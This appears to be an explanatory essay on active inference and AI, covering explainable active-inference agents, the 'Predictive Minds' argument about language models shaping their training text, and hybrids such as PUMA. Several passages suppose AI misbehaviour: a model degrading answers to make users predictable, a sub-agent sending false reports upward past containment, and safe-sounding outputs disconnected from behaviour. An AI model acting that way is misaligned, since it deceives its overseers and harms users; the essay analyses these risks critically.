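Even if active inference can't match deep learning's performance, people might choose it for jobs where they need to understand the agent. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) makes this case. Its seven authors all worked with VERSES.

The first part is the model, whose designers label each factor so that a reader can see from the structure what contributes to a decision. Committing to such a model, they write, "dissolves the explainability problem". They hope to extend this to large systems through an open standard for describing places, things and processes, so that different machines use the same labels. Their intended readers are people "fluent in the operation of such models", which excludes most people affected by an AI system's decisions.

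In the second part, the agent reports on itself. The first level of its model chooses actions, the second treats the first level's beliefs as data and directs attention among them, and the third keeps track of where attention is. A language model then turns the model's contents into ordinary sentences. The paper cites a simulated agent from 2019 that could report its own emotional states, but the design described here is a proposal, with no experiment.

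The weak point is translating the agent's calculation into sentences. For example, the assistant switched from guessing to asking when its designer lowered the preferred probability of failure. A language model might well explain the switch as "I asked because I wanted to find out what you meant." That explanation is plausible but wrong, since guessing would have revealed the same thing. Albarracin and colleagues themselves call language models black boxes, so someone would have to check the explanations against the agent's calculation.

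### What people can read in each kind of model

The assistant is about as readable as an agent can be, because anyone who understands the formula can predict from its few numbers that the assistant will ask, and that it will go back to guessing if the preference for failure rises above about 0.045.

Even so, the labels may be wrong once an agent has learned its own tables. Suppose the designer names one hidden state "wants the spelling corrected" and the other "wants the text shortened", then lets the assistant learn from conversations. The assistant could learn to use the first state for users who want a shorter text and the second for those who want the spelling corrected. Its predictions and actions would be the same as if the labels were correct, so ordinary testing would not reveal the swap. If the designer had written preferences over those states, the assistant would pursue the wrong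 one.

AXIOM is larger but still has recognisable parts. An engineer can list the objects it has found, with their positions and colours, and pick out the clusters in which it predicts losing a point. When it failed to recognise recoloured objects, the model showed that it had classified them as new types. But one agent may have thousands of clusters, and its actions depend on how they interact over 32 simulated steps in hundreds of plans, so an engineer more or less has to run it to find out what it will do.

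The road-crossing game shows the limits of AXIOM's readability. Heins and colleagues traced its collisions with cars to the merging of its clusters, but they were explaining scores they already had. Nothing suggests that anyone had predicted the collisions from the clusters.

In the neural version, most of the labels are gone. Nuijten and de Vries never attach preferences to their agent's hidden states because, they say, those states have "no fixed meaning". The agent also retrains its networks every 100 steps, which changes the hidden states again, so any interpretation of them could soon become useless.

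People can still read the agent's reward function and the observations it predicts for its plan, and they can map where it expects to learn most. After one episode with the pendulum, the typical information gain was 0.038 nats in states the agent had visited and 0.105 in states it hadn't. The agent then headed for unvisited states in which the pendulum swings fast. A person with the map could have made a fair guess at what it would do next. That map fits on a page because the pendulum's state has two dimensions, but nobody could draw the full map for a robot arm with a dozen joints.

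Language models have begun to produce something similar. Zeng and colleagues' system has them write each ARC-AGI-3 game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. A programmer can read and correct the program or the files, much like a hand-written table. But nobody can read the network that writes them in the same way. GPT-6 Astra did far better when it could retain reasoning that ARC Prize describes as opaque than when it had only its own notes, although the difference may be due to how much it could carry forward rather than whether people could read it.

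### Whether reading helps

Readable parts are useful for safety if they let people predict what an agent will do or correct it when it goes wrong. Researchers have shown a little of this. Torresan and colleagues changed a small agent's preferences and saw its routes change, and deleting the learned counts from the Pepper agents made them explore again. In both cases, the agent's builders made the change.

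None of the works discussed here tested whether people other than the developers can understand an agent's model. A fairly simple experiment would be to give one group of engineers access to the model and another group only recordings of the agent's behaviour, then ask each group what the agent will do in a new situation and how to correct a planted fault. AXIOM would be a good subject because its code is public and its trouble with traffic is already documented. The engineers would have to examine its model before the agent reached the road.

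## What does active inference say about language models?

Some researchers argue that a language model is already an unusual kind of active inference agent and may become a more typical one. Others want to build active inference agents out of language models, which already contain a lot of knowledge about the world, so nobody has to write it out in tables.

### Are language models active inference agents?

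The answer depends on what "active inference" means. *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, an online essay, distinguishes an architecture for building intelligent systems from a theory of agency. Language models lack the architecture, since they have no separate preference distribution and no list of policies to score. The theory of agency is broader and covers any system that changes its predictions or its observations to make them match.

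*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models nearly fit active inference. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, called a token. The usual measure of its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is the same quantity as surprise. Kulveit and colleagues compare this training to perception. Because text reflects the world, a model that predicts text well has to represent much of the world.

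Kulveit and colleagues also use the comparison to explain why language models make things up. Training a model is like having it hear only snatches of other people's conversations, with the speakers, year and setting changing every few minutes. If someone says that heretics must die, the line could come from history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a good predictor has to keep all three possibilities open. They therefore expect a system trained this way to make false statements, and suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly sequence. They also suggest marking which text the model wrote, because otherwise its output becomes part of its input like any other text.

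A language model's outputs are its actions on this account. People publish them on web pages, carry out plans that the model suggested, and pick up its ways of explaining things. What was mostly missing in 2023 was the other half of the loop, in which the model perceives the effects of its actions. Developers trained a new model about once a year, and little of what the old one had done fed back into the new one. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close the loop, each tighter than the one before:

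1. Text that a model wrote ends up on the internet and in the next model's training data.
2. Developers use conversations with users to train later versions of the same model.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

### How a predictor could change what it predicts

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, describe how a language model might bring the text people write closer to its own beliefs. In their example, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula, and many people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those papers and blogs, which strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation.

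A simple example shows how this could lower surprise. Suppose people use two names for the same idea, each half the time, so even a perfect predictor has an average surprise of 0.69 nats per use. A language model always writes the first name, and its output makes up 40 per cent of the next training set. The first name then accounts for 70 per cent of uses in that set, and the perfect predictor's average surprise falls to 0.61. If people copy the new proportions in their own writing, the first name's share rises to 82 per cent in the next round and the average surprise falls to 0.47.

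Kulveit and Hadshar stress that none of this requires the model to want anything. They call it "borderline obvious" that a language model's outputs affect the world, are moderately confident that the loop will close, and describe the consequences as speculative.

The caution about the consequences is justified, because the example shows less than it seems to. Ordinary training on text fits the model to whatever text it receives, without accounting for how that text would have differed if the model had written something else. A human teacher's explanation that spread as widely would strengthen the corresponding computation just as much. The loop therefore makes text more like the model's output, but does not by itself produce a model that chooses its outputs because they will make later text easier to predict.

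Evidence for the stronger claim would be a model that gave less useful answers that made users' replies more predictable, and did so increasingly with each round of training on its own conversations. A comparison model, trained on the same amount of conversation between users and a different system, should not show the same trend. If the phrases the model uses most made up a growing share of text on the internet, that would show only that its output was being repeated. Neither *Predictive Minds* nor the earlier essay includes an experiment.

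Kulveit and colleagues also predict that a tighter loop will make models more self-aware, meaning better at working out facts about themselves and their situation. They compare a model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair colour would help the person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better.

### Agents trained with rewards

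By late 2026, language models quickly observe the effects of their actions within a single task. For example, a model working as a programmer runs its code, reads the error message and tries again within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues correctly expected that commercial incentives would lead developers to make models act more independently.

Developers turned language models into agents largely through reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes such agents in terms of states, actions, policies and rewards. *Predictive Minds* had suggested that a drive to modify the world could arise from minimising prediction error alone, without anyone trying to make the models agent-like. Agents that developers deliberately trained to act are poor evidence for that, because when one of them changes a file, the most likely explanation is that changing files earned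 rewards in training.

Reinforcement learning also gives a language model something like preferences, which a pure text predictor lacks. Kulveit and Hadshar note that theories of human active inference usually include "fixed priors", beliefs that resist revision and so work like wants. Kenny similarly contrasts a language model, whose predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, with an animal, whose predictions must also match the range of states in which it normally lives. A text predictor can continue a recipe or a ransom note equally well, without preferring either. Further training with rewards makes some continuations much more probable than others, which resembles adding a preference distribution. But this preference comes from the reward, as it did for AXIOM, and is spread across the network's weights, where nobody can read it.

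### Does text lack something that experience provides?

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues take a different view in a 2024 article. According to Kulveit and colleagues, who responded to an earlier version, Pezzulo's group argues that living things and language models both have generative models but acquire them differently. On this view, an animal learns by acting for a purpose and predicting what will happen. This ties its knowledge to its senses and movements, and gives it a core understanding of the world and a sense that things matter, both of which a system that only reads lacks.

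The part of this argument about learning through action is weaker now because GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying moves and watching the results. That is purposeful interaction, though only on a grid. Language models still learn in the opposite order to animals, absorbing an enormous amount of text before they act. This may leave gaps in their understanding of physical things, but it does not prevent them from acting competently in software.

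Reinforcement learning does less to answer the point that nothing matters to a language model. When a model fails a task, it gets a lower reward and training adjusts the network, but this doesn't show whether the failure matters to the model. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own standard of success. They also consider the objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, and that real autonomy might require a material body. In reply to the general worry about bodies, Kulveit and colleagues argue that a language model has no tangible body but still interacts physically with the world through the computers it runs on and the people who read its output.

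The dispute over whether anything matters to an AI agent is less urgent for safety than it sounds, because an agent that deletes a hospital's records does the same damage either way.

### Preferences written as sentences

Wen, who works at IBM, starts from the other end. In Wen's view, an active inference agent's tables of numbers are hard to design, do not scale to real environments, and in complex settings are no easier to read than a neural network's weights. Wen proposes to replace the tables with sentences that a language model writes and interprets. The examples concern the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles in which a solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another:

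| Part of the model | Example, paraphrased from Wen |
|---|---|
| A, how states produce observations | If the pattern has diagonal symmetry, matching cells should appear on both sides of the diagonal |
| B, how actions change states | Rotating the pattern turns it 90 degrees clockwise and keeps its structure |
| C, preferences | Keep the solution simple, with 95 per cent confidence, and pass every test case |
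| D, initial beliefs | Most of these puzzles change a pattern's geometry but preserve its core |

The language model compares the candidate plans in words instead of calculating their expected free energy as a number. It ranks them once by risk and ambiguity and once by preferences and information gain, and repeats this until the two rankings match. The two comparisons correspond to equivalent formulas for expected free energy, so different rankings would reveal a mistake. Matching rankings are only weak evidence that the ranking is correct, because the same model makes both comparisons and may make the same mistake twice.

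Wen would arrange many such agents in layers. Preferences pass down from each layer to the next, and human values form the outermost layer. Reports of prediction errors pass upwards, and agents attend first to the largest errors. An agent that has chosen a plan can carry it out, hand it to an agent with a good record, or advertise for a new agent. If an agent gets stuck, it creates specialists. If errors persist, a higher agent creates new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs.

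Wen claims that the layers contain failures, because each agent sits behind a Markov blanket and its errors cannot pass through without approval from above. But a Markov blanket is a statistical boundary that reports cross, so a lower agent can pass an error upward by sending a convincing but false report. Creating agents with new preferences is also hard to reconcile with Wen's plan to start with fixed safety constraints, because some part of the system would have to recognise when a new preference conflicts with them.

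Wen calls the work conceptual and its predictions hypothetical, and reports no test of its safety claims, including the claim that minimising surprise makes an agent easier to correct.

### Does the written preference control the system?

A readable preference is useful for safety only if it determines what the system does. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats a language model agent's behaviour as a combination of two policies. The language model's policy governs the text it produces, and the other policy belongs to the scaffold, the software that manages prompts, tools and memory. Wen's preferences are part of the scaffold, but the language model interprets them, predicts each plan's outcome and compares the outcomes.

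*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a setup in which one language model chooses actions, predicts the next state and judges the reward, using a separate prompt for each task. This separates beliefs from goals only in the text of the prompts, because the same network handles both, and tendencies from its training affect every task.

Those tendencies can change a decision even when the preferences are specified exactly. For example, with the stricter preferences that made it ask, the assistant that can guess, ask or wait switches to guessing once it is more than 68 per cent sure which reading the user meant. If an overconfident language model supplies this probability and outputs 90 per cent when the evidence supports only 50, the assistant guesses, although at even odds guessing scores worse than doing nothing. Someone who read only the preferences could not predict this error.

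Sentences are also less exact than numbers. That assistant guessed when its preferred probability of failure was 5 per cent and asked when it was 1 per cent, but the instruction "Avoid failure" is consistent with both preferences.

Wen raises a version of this problem when discussing Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles. Wen warns that the model may learn to produce "safe-sounding" answers that have little to do with its behaviour. Wen thinks active inference offers stronger guarantees because of its mathematical basis. But the mathematics applies to agents that minimise free energy, and a language model that discusses free energy may not be minimising it. Engineers could test how much a written preference controls an agent's behaviour by changing the preference while keeping the same language model, then changing the model while keeping the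 preference the same. If changing the model affected the behaviour more, the preference would be closer to a description of the behaviour than a control on it.

### Hybrids that researchers have built

Several groups have built simpler combinations of active inference and language models. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (Prakki, 2024) describes an early one, in which an active inference agent controls a language model's prompts and searches. The agent's hidden states describe the prompt, the search and the information gathered so far, and its observations are seven measures of quality. The agent first gathered information and then tested particular prompts.

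Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrator*, used two small OpenAI models to explore mazes. After each step, the software gave an agent a "free energy" score and adjusted its instructions. In some runs, a third copy of the model coordinated the other two:

| Model and maze | No feedback | With feedback | With feedback and coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, medium | 10 of 33 | 26 of 36 | 25 of 25 |
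| GPT-4.1-nano, hard | Not tested | 22 of 26 | 23 of 32 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 0 of 11 | 20 of 25 | 20 of 24 |
| GPT-5-nano, hard | Not tested | 23 of 36 | 23 of 30 |

Feedback helped a great deal, but the score has little to do with free energy as active inference defines it. The score is the entropy of the words in an agent's messages, used as a stand-in for information gain, minus the average of five penalties for faults such as going back and forth or returning to dead ends. A higher score is better, whereas lower free energy is usually better, and there is no preference distribution. Warnings about dead ends should help an agent in a maze whatever theory they come from, and these results do not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the entropy term.

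*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) applies the theory during training instead. Its method, FREIA, rewards a language model with an approximation of expected free energy, which depends partly on how much the model's sampled answers agree. If the model gives one of two candidate answers nine times out of ten, its confidence by this measure is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Consensus is therefore a risky basis for reward when a model consistently makes the same mistake.

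PUMA, the system in *Know You Before You Speak*, comes closer to a full active inference agent. It counsels people about changing their behaviour. At each turn it estimates how ready the client is to change, predicts how each kind of reply would affect that, and chooses the kind with the lowest expected free energy. With an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, PUMA brought 75.9 per cent of simulated clients to the point of preparing to change, compared with 52 per cent for the best competing system. Without expected free energy, the figure fell to 62.1 per cent. These percentages match a group of 29 clients, so the fall would be from 22 clients to 18, which could easily be chance.

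Language models also played the clients and graded the counselling. PUMA averaged 4.37 and real counsellors 3.85, but the gap may reflect what language models tend to score highly more than what makes good counselling. PUMA's preferences apply to what the client says next, so a client who merely claims to be ready satisfies them. A system that chooses replies for their effect on a person's state of mind could just as easily be used to make that person more willing to buy something.

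The most careful of these studies is also the most modest. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, use expected free energy only to decide whether an assistant should ask for more information before it acts. In one version of their rule, a question is worth asking if

information gain > λ × cost

where λ converts the cost, such as the number of tokens, into units of information. If λ is 0.02 nats per token, a question that settles an even choice between two options gains 0.693 nats. It is worth asking at a cost of 24 tokens (0.48) but not at 48 (0.96).

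Dutta and colleagues first tested how well seven language models ask questions without such a rule. Each model had to identify a hidden item among 25 to 300 candidates by asking about one attribute at a time. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the calculated optimal strategy required. All seven, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026, and none could use tools. A model that could write a short program to track the candidates would probably do much better.

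In a second experiment, a program decided which questions to ask before GPT-4o wrote a product description. The user had a hidden preference for tone, length and format, with two options for each. With no questions, 1 in 24 descriptions (4.2 per cent) in the final test met the requirements. With up to two well-chosen questions, 9 in 24 (37.5 per cent) did, using about twice as many tokens.

The successful version used weights as well as information gain. Dutta and colleagues gave format a weight of 1, length 0.6 and tone 0.25. Their automatic checker ignored tone, but an assistant guided only by information gain would have given learning about tone the same priority as learning about format and length. They present active inference as a compact way to design the part of a system that decides what to find out, not as a rival to reinforcement learning.

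In this experiment the written rule controls the questions, because the program calculates every score and the language model only writes the description at the end. The program can do this because there are only eight possible combinations of tone, length and format. PUMA deals with open conversation, where a language model has to supply the beliefs and predictions on which the scores depend.
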